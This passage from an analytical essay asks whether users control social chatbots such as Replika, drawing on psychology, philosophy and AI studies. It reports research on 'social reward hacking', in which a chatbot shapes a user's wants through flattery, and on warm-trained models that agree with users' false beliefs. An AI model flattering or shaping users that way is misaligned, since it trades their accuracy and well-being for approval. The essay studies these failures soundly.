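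Waytz and colleagues proposed that people see minds in things partly because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings, and that when something baffles them, they fall back on what they know best, which is people. In the first of their six studies, students whose computers gave trouble more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students). The correlation does not show what caused what.

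The second study is closest to Natale and Depounti's question because it varied the user's control. Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, half of them in a version that gave the owner control. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In one version, the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on her when she presses snooze, while in the other she can't choose which it does. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the programmable gadgets at 5.11 on average and over the others at 2.85. They rated the gadgets they could not control as having more of a mind, but the averages were 2.02 and 1.69, both near the bottom of the scale. They also found those gadgets less attractive and less efficient.

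Waytz and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 people in a brain scanner, partly to find out whether "a mind of its own" was only a figure of speech. The difference in ratings was larger, 2.73 against 1.58 on a five-point scale. The unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that people use when they think about other people's minds. That region has other functions too, so the scans make it more likely, but not certain, that people meant the phrase literally.

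In the fourth study, 55 museum visitors used a computer to ask a robot ten yes-or-no questions. Its answers were unrelated to the questions. Some visitors got five of each answer in random order, while others got eight of one and two of the other. Visitors who got the even mix rated the robot highest on having a mind (1.87 on a five-point scale, against 1.57 for mostly yes and 1.26 for mostly no), though the difference from mostly yes was not statistically significant. No visitor controlled the robot, so unpredictability seems to have some effect even when control does not vary.

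These results support a weaker claim than premise 2. According to the premise, conduct seems to be the machine's own *only* if the user did not determine it, but in the gadget study a lack of control merely raised the ratings by a third of a point. A programmable Clocky is also both controllable and predictable, so the study does not show which property mattered. A chatbot can be controllable without being predictable, since a user may instruct it to be blunt and still not know what it will say. None of the six studies tested that combination.

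The studies also give little support to the idea that unpredictability seems human. Waytz and colleagues asked 39 people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable. The result may not hold for conversation.

The last two studies complicate the argument. In the fifth, 63 people watched the same videos of a robot, and those who could win a dollar for each correct guess about its next action saw more of a mind in it (2.20 against 1.65 on a seven-point scale). How much the robot's behaviour seemed its own therefore depended partly on what the viewer was trying to do. In the sixth, 42 people described some things as if they had human minds and others objectively. They then felt better able to understand and predict the things they had humanised. Seeing a mind in a machine may therefore restore some of the feeling of mastery that people lacked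 when they began to see one. A user could find a chatbot more social and feel more in control of it without being able to make it do anything more.

Replika's users provide more direct evidence, some of it in favour of premise 2. *Wild dreams and small routines* (Depounti and Natale, 2025) reports interviews with 20 women who used the app, most of them daily. One reasoned that her Replika must be at least "semi-sentient" because it gave responses "that I did not personally type in". Her reason is premise 2 almost word for word, though she concluded far more from it than that Replika was social.

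The Reddit forum shows that escaping the user's control is not enough to make a machine seem social. Some members who had confided something personal received a therapy script in reply, found it unoriginal, and would have preferred an answer from the language model. They had no control over the script, but it did not seem to be the bot's own either, presumably because they could tell that someone at the company had written it. For these users, at least, such scripts made Replika seem more like a machine, although unrequested scripts are Natale and Depounti's leading example of how it seems spontaneous.

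### Controlling a game without choosing the moves

Ordinary examples count against Premise 3, which equates high control with determining what the machine does. Someone playing chess against a computer can set the program's strength, take back moves and stop whenever she likes. She does not choose the program's moves; if she did, she would be playing against herself. It would be strange to say that she lacks control over the activity, or that a program that follows all her settings has escaped her control.

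Sparring is similar, except that the partner is a person rather than a program. A boxer with a bruised rib agrees with his partner on three rounds of light contact, with no punches to the left side. Within those terms the partner chooses his own punches, and the practice is useful because the boxer cannot predict them.

In improvised theatre each performer has less control. An actress can steer a scene by what she says, but her partner's next line may move it from a hospital to a submarine, and by convention she goes along with it. She has decided to perform, and with whom, but beyond that she has only influence, which is arguably too little to count as "high control".

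The examples suggest that "determine" in the argument can mean either choosing each act or setting limits on the acts. If it means choosing each act, premise 2 is plausible but premise 3 is false, because the chess player has high control over the program but chooses none of its moves. If it means setting limits, premise 3 is plausible but premise 2 is false, because the program's moves seem to be its own even though she set its strength. The argument works only if both premises are true in the same sense of "determine", and they do not seem to be.

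Natale and Depounti could fairly answer that conversation is not much like chess. The rules limit what a chess program can do, so it cannot bring up the player's divorce. An unwelcome move can at most lose her the game, whereas an unwelcome remark can hurt her. The boxer can also state his limits in a sentence, and his partner will understand what they are for. Someone confiding in a chatbot cannot list beforehand everything she would not want to hear. Limits therefore give people a great deal of control when the possible acts are few or harmless, but less in open-ended conversation.

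This is a good reason to expect less control over a companion than over a chess program, but it does not rule out high control. Natale and Depounti's wording is inconsistent on this point. In their conclusion they write that "a full control of the experience" escapes users, which the argument supports. But their open question is about high control, which a chess player has without having full control.

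### The user who remembers the dial

If users can set limits, the obvious design is to let them choose how independent the companion should be. Suppose a man sets an app's disagreement dial to seven out of ten. That evening he says he is going to lend his brother money, and the chatbot tells him this is unwise. He may take the remark as an opinion, or he may remember the dial and feel that he is hearing his own setting. If so, the dial has undermined the sense of independence it was meant to adjust. Chess players have a milder version of this problem when they beat a program after lowering its strength, because they know the setting helped them win.

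This reply to the chess example improves on premise 2 because it concerns only the control that a user remembers having. The forum offers some support for it. Replika sold personality traits such as "caring", "sassy" and "shy". Members felt that buying them defeated the purpose, because the bot ought to develop a personality through "training", the company's word for teaching the bot about oneself and one's world. Both methods shape the bot, but a user can more easily remember a purchase than months of conversation as the cause of a particular remark. Depounti and colleagues add that the users' creative role was largely an illusion. The app offered limited personalisation and little or no access to anything beneath the interface. If they are right, the members preferred the method that made it harder to see how little they controlled.

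Other users remember their settings and are not bothered. One of the women in *Wild dreams and small routines* said that her Replika seemed to have "a little mind of his own". She knew she had selected some of his characteristics, but said he came up with many other things by himself. Another had trained hers to help with her diet and called it "the ultimate assistant butler", and also described the relationship as a marriage.

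Depounti and Natale explain such combinations with Peppino Ortoleva's idea of "low-intensity myths", stories that people can entertain without firmly believing them. Many of the women wavered between calling Replika software and suspecting that it had feelings. If a machine can seem more or less social, remembering a setting may weaken the impression without ending it. But these women were keen users who had volunteered through online Replika communities. People for whom the settings had ruined the experience had probably stopped using the app and so would not have volunteered. The gadget study doesn't provide the missing evidence, because its participants read about programmable gadgets but never programmed one.

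The effect probably depends on what the setting fixes. A man who asks a friend for an honest opinion does not discount the answer because he asked for it, since the friend might have approved of the loan. A dial set to seven may make the chatbot object to seven plans out of ten, whether they are good or bad, in which case he is right to discount its objections. An instruction such as "tell me when you think I'm making a mistake" would control the chatbot's manner just as firmly, but its answer would still depend on the plan, so he could remember giving the instruction and have no reason to take the answer less seriously.

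### What the authors have added since

Natale and Depounti limit their claim. They call Replika "a particular case" and note that companion chatbots are marginal compared with voice assistants. They also concede that a closer focus on what users do, as in social anthropology or science and technology studies, might complicate their picture. For example, one woman they later interviewed pasted news articles into Replika so that it could talk her through them, although Replika's website advises against using it as an assistant. An analysis of the interface would easily miss this kind of control, in which users decide what the machine is for.

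The 2024 article also leaves a tension unresolved. Natale holds that some deception is built into every social machine, and the article recommends user control as a defence against the harm this might do. If machines seem social by withholding control, that defence will be weakest in the most sociable machines.

In October 2025 the journal *New Media & Society* published a special issue on artificial sociality. Its introduction, by Depounti and Natale, shifts the emphasis from interfaces to companies. According to Loughborough University's *The 'illusion' of social AI*, Depounti and Natale argue that technology companies deliberately cultivate an illusion of friendship to keep people engaged. Depounti says customisation is one of the features that encourage users to project emotions onto a companion, and that the company profits from this.

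In the 2024 account, users wanted customisation as well as spontaneity, and the two seemed to conflict. In the newer account, choosing a companion's appearance and character engages the user more deeply. Customisation could therefore make a machine seem more social, contrary to the conclusion of the numbered argument, although choosing an avatar's hair gives the user little extra control.

Two articles in the issue examine Replika's users. Pan, Fortunati and Edwards studied an early online community and found that members put a lot of thought and feeling into training their bots. They consider this labour that the company exploits. Members also saw Replika as an intermediary between themselves and the company, which Pan and colleagues call ventriloquism. In *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots*, Gina Neff and Peter Nagy examine how users adapted after a series of updates in 2023 changed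 how Replika responded to them.

After updates, Replika bots became duller, more repetitive and less like themselves, a period the Reddit forum called the "post-update blues". One woman interviewed in 2023 said that hers used to have its own thoughts about books and politics without her prompting, but that after the updates, "He's just an AI now." Users have less control over updates than over almost anything else a companion does, because updates arrive unasked and have unpredictable effects. If machines seemed social only by escaping control, a newly updated Replika should have seemed especially alive.

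## The view that control is the wrong demand to make of a relationship

Shneiderman disagrees with Natale and Depounti about how far users can control a social machine, but all three think such control is worth having. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that control is the right standard, because people do not usually judge a friendship or a marriage by how much control it gives them. They would rather ask whether a machine's approval is worth anything, how the machine treats the people it talks to, and how it affects their ability to live by their own values.

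### Praise from a servant

The oldest of these arguments comes from Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). The philosopher Joe Saunders reconstructs it in *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025). Two people each want the other to recognize them as free. They fight to the death, and the winner gains nothing because the loser is dead and cannot recognize him. In the next version, one of them surrenders out of fear of death. The winner becomes a master, and the loser becomes a servant who works for him and defers to him.

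The master fought for recognition, but Hegel calls what he gets from the servant "one-sided and unequal", because the master does not regard the servant as independent. The master also depends on the servant to deal with the material world for him. Saunders quotes Robert Stern, who reads the master as "exercising a control that is worthless to it", and Robert Brandom, who compares the master to a celebrity who despises the fans who made him one. A man who sets his chatbot to admire him and enjoys the admiration seems to be in the master's position, or a slightly worse one, because the servant could have refused.

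*The tragedy of the master* (Coeckelbergh, 2015) applies Hegel's story of master and slave to automation. Coeckelbergh thinks the main problem is that we remain masters, and that automation threatens to make us vulnerable, alienated and automated ones, rather than that robots will enslave us, as people have long warned. The argument mainly develops Hegel's point about dependence. Coeckelbergh defines work as mixing one's labour with nature, so repairing a machine counts as work but only supervising it does not, and the repairer has know-how that the supervisor lacks. The social equivalent might be a woman who has a chatbot write all her letters of condolence and gradually loses the ability to write them herself. More control would not help her, because she could approve every word and still lose that ability.

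Coeckelbergh then questions the whole vocabulary of masters and slaves, including its assumptions about how people relate to technology. He still finds it useful for drawing attention to relations between people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses work.

The recognition argument doesn't cover every case, even when both parties are human. Saunders points out that it works only if the master wants recognition from the servant. Frantz Fanon wrote that the colonial master laughed at the slave's consciousness and wanted only work. Allen Wood adds that masters can get recognition from one another. Many chatbot users are in a similar position. Someone who wants help with a diet is asking for work, and someone with a loving family already has recognition. The argument applies only to users who want the machine's regard for its own sake.

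Saunders's main objection is that mastery is wrong because it dominates someone, whether or not it also disappoints the master. The objection applies to machines only if there is someone in the machine to dominate.

### Whether a machine could mean it

In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank (2017) draw up a "job description" for a robot capable of mutual love. Based on common ideas about love, they require that the lovers be a good match, value each other as particular individuals, and be committed to each other.

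Commitment is the requirement that bears most directly on control. In *Love and Robots*, an article from the University of Michigan's Rackham Graduate School, Nyholm says that a programmer could make a robot follow someone around, but that this would leave out choice. People value a commitment partly because the other person could one day leave. Nyholm thinks a robot that weighed its options by its own preferences might come close to choosing. *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* concludes that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle, but that engineers are unlikely to build a suitable robot soon.

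Freedom from the user's control may be necessary for commitment, but it is not sufficient. A company could easily build an AI companion that ends one relationship in a hundred at random, and no user could prevent it. Nobody would feel more loved by the companions that stayed, because their staying would not reflect any view of the user.

The sociologist Margaret Archer is more hopeful about friendship with robots. In her account, friendship produces trust, reciprocity and a shared orientation towards the goals of joint action, and slavery is the extreme example of a human relation unlike it. She argues that robots' supposed lack of morals, emotions and consciousness is less of a barrier than people think. Emotion, for instance, is not always needed for people to act on what they care about, as when they keep spare light bulbs. Nor does it always lead them to act. A photograph of a dead child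 on an Aegean beach moved many people to tears but not to help asylum seekers.

In Archer's thought experiment, robots can learn, correct their own errors and adapt to a task, and friendship with them would grow out of working together. A robot would acquire a sense of "we" with its human partner before it had any sense of "I". But humans assign the task, so even on this hopeful account the relationship begins under human direction. Presumably humans would have to loosen their control later, because a robot whose aims all come from its user has none of its own to share.

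Other writers ask for less than mutual recognition. Juchniewicz (2024) proposes a one-sided model for relations between humans and technology, based on "adequate regard". *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* argues that a technological object can fill the role of Hegel's other, and cites soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. The soldiers' behavior shows that people can give a machine something like recognition, but not that the machine can return it.

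The recognition argument therefore gives little reason to object to control over present chatbots. Control spoils recognition only when the controlled party could otherwise have given it, as Hegel's servant could. If the man's chatbot is incapable of admiring him, he would gain nothing if the company removed every setting he could use to influence it. His mistake would be looking to such a machine for recognition at all. If a robot ever did meet Nyholm and Frank's requirements, controlling it would spoil its love, but Saunders's objection would be far more serious, because the robot's owner would be dominating someone.

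A more modest version of the argument does apply to chatbots, because praise, like disagreement, is evidence. If a writer tells a chatbot to admire her stories, she learns no more from its praise than a man would learn from objections if he had set their number with a disagreement dial.

### How a machine treats the person it addresses

*Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery, 2024) is about the regard a machine's behaviour shows for its user. Developers commonly want a language model's outputs to be helpful, honest and harmless. Alberts and colleagues object that an output can meet these criteria and still be insulting in context. One of their examples is "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" They propose an interactional ethics, under which we would judge a system by how it treats a particular person in a particular situation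 and over the whole relationship.

Alberts and colleagues use respect as their standard, in a sense that goes back to a distinction by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Appraisal respect is admiration for a merit, such as someone's honesty. Recognition respect means giving due weight, in how one acts, to some fact about a person. In its moral form, that fact is that they are a person. One might doubt that a machine can respect anyone, and the philosopher Dina Babushkina has argued that a robot can only convey the attitudes of the people behind it. Alberts and colleagues reply that designers cannot fully control what a language model writes, and that users may feel disrespected whatever anyone intended. They therefore define respect by behaviour and justify it by its psychological effects.

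They derive duties to affirm the user's sense of autonomy, competence and self-worth. A chatbot should let people negotiate how it speaks to them, and wait until they ask before giving extra help. It should apologise only if it will then behave differently. It should not abruptly change the subject, as Day did when it told a participant that heavy topics bored it.

Control over a system does not guarantee that it will treat its user well. *Designing Social Actors* (Alberts, 2024) describes the morning of an imagined smartphone user called Sam. Her therapy chatbot asks whether she is angry with it, her language app sends her a picture of a gun, and a fitness watch reproaches someone on the bus who is eating a croissant. Sam could delete these apps, but they would still have treated her badly.

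Yet several of the duties that Alberts and colleagues propose still require control. A system should not act on a user's behalf without permission, and it could display the interests it has inferred so that the user can dispute them. In some settings they would replace conversation with menus and buttons, which make the options visible and put less emotional pressure on people. Shneiderman would probably approve of all this, but Alberts and colleagues justify it differently. They hold that people are entitled to direct their own lives, and that control over the machine matters insofar as it helps them do so.

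Their approach is vulnerable to flattery because it gives moral weight to how users feel treated, and flattery can feel much like respect. Alberts and colleagues do prohibit manipulation, and Alberts notes that too much flattery can seem manipulative. But the people most susceptible to flattery are unlikely to complain about it.

### Wants that the machine has shaped

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. To align an AI system is to make it pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Developers specify those goals in a reward function and provide feedback, called the reward signal, on how well the system meets them. To keep the problem manageable, researchers have traditionally assumed that people's goals are stable, settled in advance and independent of the system. In a long relationship, however, the system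 can influence both what its user wants and how the user judges what it provides. Socioaffective alignment is the attempt to align a system with human goals while accounting for this mutual influence.

Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its makers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, the system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions, which gets it longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training a model to win users' approval can also make it flatter them. Some companies may also see little wrong with it. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive on the appeal of something "that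 never criticises you".

Suppose a man starts sending a chatbot chapters of his novel in the spring and asking for comments. He gives a thumbs-up to the kind replies and closes the app after the critical ones, and the chatbot adapts. By autumn he sends each chapter with the words "Tell me what you love about it," and the chatbot obeys every time. If we compared his instructions with its replies, we would conclude that he had been in control throughout, but its earlier replies helped to produce his later instructions. We would need experiments on flattery and dependence to learn how often this happens. But because it can happen, a system's obedience to a user's current wishes is not enough to show that it serves him.

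Kirk and colleagues take their alternative standard from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. According to the theory, people of all ages and cultures have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, in ways one endorses as one's own. Competence is the experience of being capable. Relatedness is the experience of belonging and connection with others. People need all three to do well, whether or not they ask for them, which distinguishes these needs from desires.

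Each need creates a dilemma. An assistant that does everything immediately satisfies its user today but may let her abilities decline, so Kirk and colleagues consider "friction by design", meaning deliberate obstacles to relying on it. A companion may help its user make decisions until it is hard to tell which are still the user's own. A companion that relieves loneliness may also make it easier to avoid people, who are less agreeable.

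None of this requires users to be independent. In a review of 22 studies of people and robots, Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) give the example of an employer who shares the staff's goals and values. Such an employer can support their autonomy while making clear demands of them. Glawe and colleagues also report that researchers do not yet know whether people must feel in control of their actions to experience them as their own. The studies they found mostly measured either autonomy, with questionnaires, or the feeling of control, with laboratory methods, and little work connected the two. Few studies examined long-term effects on people's lives. A chatbot that took some control away from its user and left him more autonomous would therefore be consistent with the theory, but these studies do not show how to build one.

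### A chatbot that stops flattering

Suppose the novelist sends his twelfth chapter with the usual request. This time the chatbot writes that it praised the first eleven and does not think more praise would help him. It says the middle of this one drags, and offers either to go through it with him or to leave it for tonight.

The novelist has lost some control over the next reply. But Shneiderman's kind of control is mainly over outcomes, and the refusal may help the novelist write a good book, if that is what he wants. Unlike an elevator passenger, who wants one floor at a time, he wants both to feel better tonight and to write a good book, and his message does not show which matters more to him.

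The refusal may also increase his autonomy. If he is thinking of leaving his job to write full-time, he can make that decision with new information. The effects on the other two needs are harder to predict. He may become more competent by fixing the chapter, or a curt reply may convince him that he cannot write. Kirk and colleagues worry that companions that never cause friction could leave people less able to handle conflict, so some disagreement might do him good. But if the chatbot is his only reader, he may feel rejected.

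The right response depends heavily on circumstances that the chatbot may not know. If the writer lost his father yesterday, he is probably asking for kindness, and a remark about pacing would be tactless and do nothing for his autonomy. If he writes purely for his own amusement, he may not need an accurate opinion at all.

A chatbot might not have to refuse a user who demands a glowing review. It could write the review he wants and state that he ordered it, much as a friend might say, "You want me to tell you it's brilliant? Fine, it's brilliant." He would then control the words and lose only the pretence that they were an assessment. He loses less this way than he would if the chatbot refused, because he could never have commanded an assessment that was both honest and certain to be favourable. This seems the better design in most cases, although it would not satisfy someone who wants to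 be fooled.

He also hasn't lost control if he told the chatbot in the spring to be honest with him however much he begged, because it is then obeying one of his instructions over another. Even without that instruction, he could push back, since users and chatbots tend to negotiate control from one message to the next.

### Who decides what autonomy requires

Now suppose that he never asked for honesty, that pushing back does not work, and that someone at the company has decided flattery is bad for him. If he protests that he wants flattery, the company can answer that his protest does not count because its chatbot created that want. The company could use the same answer to override almost any of his preferences in the name of his autonomy. It could limit his evenings with the app, or keep recommending a writing course that it sells.

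This objection is serious because the theory can be used to excuse disregarding a user's wishes. If those wishes may be products of manipulation, they can't settle what is good for him, and Kirk and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence. A friend who stopped praising the novelist's chapters would face the same difficulty, but he would have nothing to sell and the novelist could argue with him, whereas a company applies its policy to everyone at once. The ethics of respect strengthens the objection, since Alberts and colleagues count both unnecessary help and assuming that one knows better than the other person as condescension.

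Kirk and colleagues anticipate part of this by suggesting that a system could use information and sound argument to help people change their behaviour, "if this is sought by the user". That covers a novelist who asked for honesty. For everyone else the company must choose a default, and flattery is one option. If training taught the chatbot to flatter a novelist who has not asked for honesty, the company is already influencing him, and it cannot claim to respect his wishes by leaving things as they are. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks flattery is neutral, but it justifies little more than removing the influence that the company introduced. Limiting his evenings with the chatbot would add a new influence.

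Kirk and colleagues also want systems to help users recognise patterns "they would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". If a company guesses what the novelist would endorse, the objection stands, because it could guess whatever suited it. It would do better to have the app show him that the chatbot praised all eleven chapters, including two he later threw away, and ask whether he wants this to continue. If he says yes, it continues. He may say yes only because he has come to depend on the praise, and no procedure can completely rule that out. But he can give an answer the company does not like, while the company will rarely guess that his deeper wishes conflict with its own.

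Another reply is that paternalism contradicts self-determination theory itself. Ryan and Deci's approach opposes attempts to control people with rewards and other incentives, and Alberts and colleagues stress that on this theory the means matter at least as much as the ends, even when the aim is to help. Glawe and colleagues summarise guidelines for social robots that follow from the theory. Designers should offer choices, give meaningful reasons, acknowledge negative feelings, avoid controlling language and check whether users are still acting in line with their own values. A chatbot that refused the novelist without giving a reason would not be supporting his autonomy.

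The theory defines autonomy as an experience, which researchers usually measure by asking people. But a company that was good at giving reasons might persuade its users to feel perfectly willing about limits that mainly served the company, and those users would report high autonomy on a questionnaire. To detect the paternalism, researchers would also have to check what the users could refuse.

It is also possible that the novelist knows what he is doing. In *The Technological Future of Love*, Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021) consider technologies that would let people choose whom or what they love, such as drugs and artificial partners. More choice would fit with the value of autonomy but might undermine the vulnerability, mutuality and compromise that people now associate with love. They nevertheless argue against imposing a single model of a good relationship, because different models suit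 different people. On that view, a novelist who has seen the record of his chatbot's praise and still wants an adoring reader should probably have one.

The most convincing of these replies all involve returning some control to users, who can ask for honesty or decline it, see what the chatbot has been doing, and reject the company's idea of what is good for them. Autonomy may be the better standard for judging the relationship as a whole, but as long as the company that sells the chatbot decides what autonomy requires, users need control to protect themselves from the company's mistakes. They need control over the terms on which the chatbot responds more than over each response.

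## The view that machines should seem less social

Natale and Depounti suspect that a chatbot seems social partly because it escapes its user's control. If so, a designer who cares more about control could make it seem less social. Some researchers and the head of at least one AI company want roughly this, though most of them worry more about false beliefs and misplaced trust than about control itself. These worries overlap, since a user who thinks his chatbot would suffer if he erased its memory may not feel free to erase it, even though he can.

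### Tools and teammates

The elevators and cameras that Shneiderman admires do not imitate people. He insists that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He expects designers who stop treating them as teammates to make better use of what computers have and people lack, such as advanced sensors and information-rich displays. He also wants responsibility to rest clearly with people, and calling a computer a teammate suggests that it can share the blame.

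IBM's website for designers suggested that an AI system should "endear itself to the user" and "form a full emotional bond". Shneiderman briefly questions this in his 2020 paper without giving a reason. But according to *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), he argued in 1993 that language attributing human qualities to technology can mislead and confuse users and undermine their sense of humanity. Francesca Rossi, one of IBM's own experts, now takes a similar view. In IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, she says that AI "is not like a human being" and is "just an assistant, or an agent".

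The case against designing machines as teammates is fairly convincing where people want a job done, because a bond with the software doesn't help them do the job and may make them slower to question the software. The case is weaker for companion apps, because Shneiderman judges designs largely by whether they improve human performance, and someone who wants company isn't trying to perform a task.

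### What would have to go

*Mirages*, a position paper by Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2023), objects to "gratuitous" human-like features in systems that converse, including their choice of words. Its opening example is a chatbot's answer when asked whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. The chatbot denied having a body, experiences or emotions, but it spoke in the first person throughout and added that it understood that many people enjoy the sun. Abercrombie and colleagues rewrite the answer, replacing "I" with "generative language models" and attributing the remark about enjoyment to the training data.

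Abercrombie and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Roger Scruton to explain why small words matter. A painter adds lines and patches of colour, none of which is a face, until a face appears. In the same way, no single feature makes a machine seem human, but opinions, sympathy, pleasantries and a first name add up. Google's Duplex, which made telephone calls, included hesitations such as "um", and some people who heard it thought they were talking to a person. In another study they cite, crowdworkers judged 20 to 30% of the utterances of nine systems to be impossible for a machine to say truthfully.

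Imagine that the woman whose mother is ill tells a companion chatbot about her day, and it replies, "I'm heartbroken for you. When my own mum was in hospital I couldn't sleep either. Please don't go yet, I hate being alone at night." The reply includes a claimed feeling, an invented life story and a plea for attention. The plea affects her control most directly because, although she can still close the app, doing so would now feel like abandoning someone.

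A plainer chatbot might write, "That sounds like a hard day. Do you want to plan tomorrow's visit, or leave it for tonight?" Critics of human-like design would disagree about the first sentence. Abercrombie and colleagues would probably cut it, since they regard simulated empathy as another feature that makes a system seem human. Others would keep it and remove only the false claims.

### AI that seems conscious

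Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, belongs to the second group. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he objects to an AI that shows all the outward signs of consciousness without, in his view, being conscious. He thinks developers could build one within two or three years, mostly by combining existing techniques. He doesn't seem to object to friendliness, since he wants to build a supportive AI companion.

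Memory is central to Suleyman's argument. A system that remembers what it has written about its likes and dislikes can keep them consistent, and consistent preferences start to resemble a self. The system can then claim to suffer when someone frustrates those preferences. Nobody can check another mind directly, so people who believe the claim will be hard to refute, and he expects some of them to campaign for AI rights. He considers this dangerous because it would distract from the welfare of humans and animals and give people something new to fight over. A few people already hold such beliefs. Natale and Depounti recall the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient and would not be persuaded otherwise.

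Two of Suleyman's remarks concern human control. He asks how it would feel to delete a system that someone has had for a long time and that seems to have a sense of itself. He also observes that the fewer approvals an AI needs before it acts, the more it suggests "real, conscious agency". If he is right, requiring approval gives users a veto and also makes the machine look less like a person. Natale and Depounti suspect the same link, though they approach it from the opposite direction and Suleyman welcomes the result.

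His remedy is "personality without personhood". He thinks an AI should always present itself as an AI. It should not claim to feel shame or jealousy, claim to want to live independently, or arouse sympathy by claiming to suffer. He also wants designers to build in moments that break the illusion, similar to the labels and reminders that some laws require.

Suleyman's remedy addresses only some of the features that he says make AI systems seem conscious. He includes memory, planning and autonomy among those features, but wants to keep them because he considers them the source of an assistant's value. It is unclear whether people would stop attributing consciousness to a machine that remembers everything but avoids talking about its feelings. The remedy also depends on his being right that these systems feel nothing. If one did suffer, a rule against saying so would hide evidence of its suffering.

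### Scoring and editing the language

To reduce human-like language, developers first need to detect it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's method, HumT, relies on the fact that a language model can estimate how probable a piece of text is. They place a text after "He said" or "She said", then after "It said", and compare the probabilities that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to the results:

T(text) = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text) ]

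A positive score means that the text is more typical of a person. "Hello!" scores above zero, while a string of computer code scores below it. The method needs no list of forbidden words, but it measures tone rather than truth, so a harmless "Happy to help!" can count against a chatbot as much as a false claim to have had a childhood.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky scored how human-like the replies were in more than 400,000 examples from collections in which people had compared replies, and found that people tended to prefer the less human-like ones. Participants in a smaller study complained that pleasantries made replies longer and less informative, and that phrases like "I can imagine that feeling" could mislead. The researchers then used the score to train a model further, rewarding less human-like replies. This made its tone less human-like without hurting performance, and human judges preferred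 the results. Most people in such collections were comparing answers from general-purpose assistants, so their preferences are weak evidence about what Replika's users want, though they are good evidence against chatty search results.

Editing chatbot replies by hand to make them seem less human is harder than it looks. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to do this. At least one of the two people who assessed each reply found something human-like in about 80% of the 700 examples. The researchers used the rewrites and earlier literature to identify 28 kinds of edit, including removing "I", removing advice and correcting typing errors, which some participants considered human.

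Some edits conflicted. Participants deleted "maybe" from one reply because doubt seemed human, and added it to another because a firm opinion seemed human. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say that it was "a young AI" in those years, which discloses that it is a machine but keeps the fictional youth. The study did not test how well the edits work. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five had checked whether the changes made the system seem less human.

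The automatic scores have problems too. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. A warmth score built like HumT matched their judgments of which reply was more empathetic in only 31% of comparisons, whereas GPT-4o matched them in 78%. Warmth and empathy are not the same, and HumT measures neither directly, but the result is a reason not to use such a score as the only test of what a companion may write.

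### What warmth does to accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether a friendlier tone does harm even when the content stays the same. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five language models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, further on the rewritten replies. They compared each model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

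The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. In the final version of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, because the warm models were more likely to agree. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the study's average for plain questions.

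Further training in any tone can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold-trained models did about as well as the original models or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently than training did. The phrase "can reduce accuracy" in the paper's new title fits the evidence better than "makes them less reliable" in the old one.

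Shi and colleagues dispute the explanation. They argue that the comparison needed models trained on the same sort of conversations with the tone unchanged, so they trained some. In three models of about 8 billion parameters, training on the unchanged conversations did at least as much harm as training on the warm ones. For example, the Llama model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 in both cases. They attribute the harm to the mismatch between the long casual chats used in training and the short factual tests.

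The two results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which further training may damage more easily. The cold-trained models that held up were all larger. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues chose training examples that resembled the tests, and most of the losses shrank. But warm training still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its separately measured beliefs. The Llama model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. When the tone varied with the subject, warm for emotional support but direct for mathematics, it fell only to 0.42, and the other two models also did better than with uniform warmth. Warmth itself probably makes models somewhat worse, but by less than the first study suggested, and designers can avoid part of the loss by varying the tone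 with the subject.

These errors also take control away from the user. The woman may ask whether her mother can safely take two medicines together and say that she thinks so. If she is wrong and a warm model agrees because she is upset, she will decide based on false information while feeling well supported.

Making models more factual can also make them colder, which does not make them better tools. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them fail more often to validate users when the situation called for it. About half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test, even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth increased these failures in two of four models.

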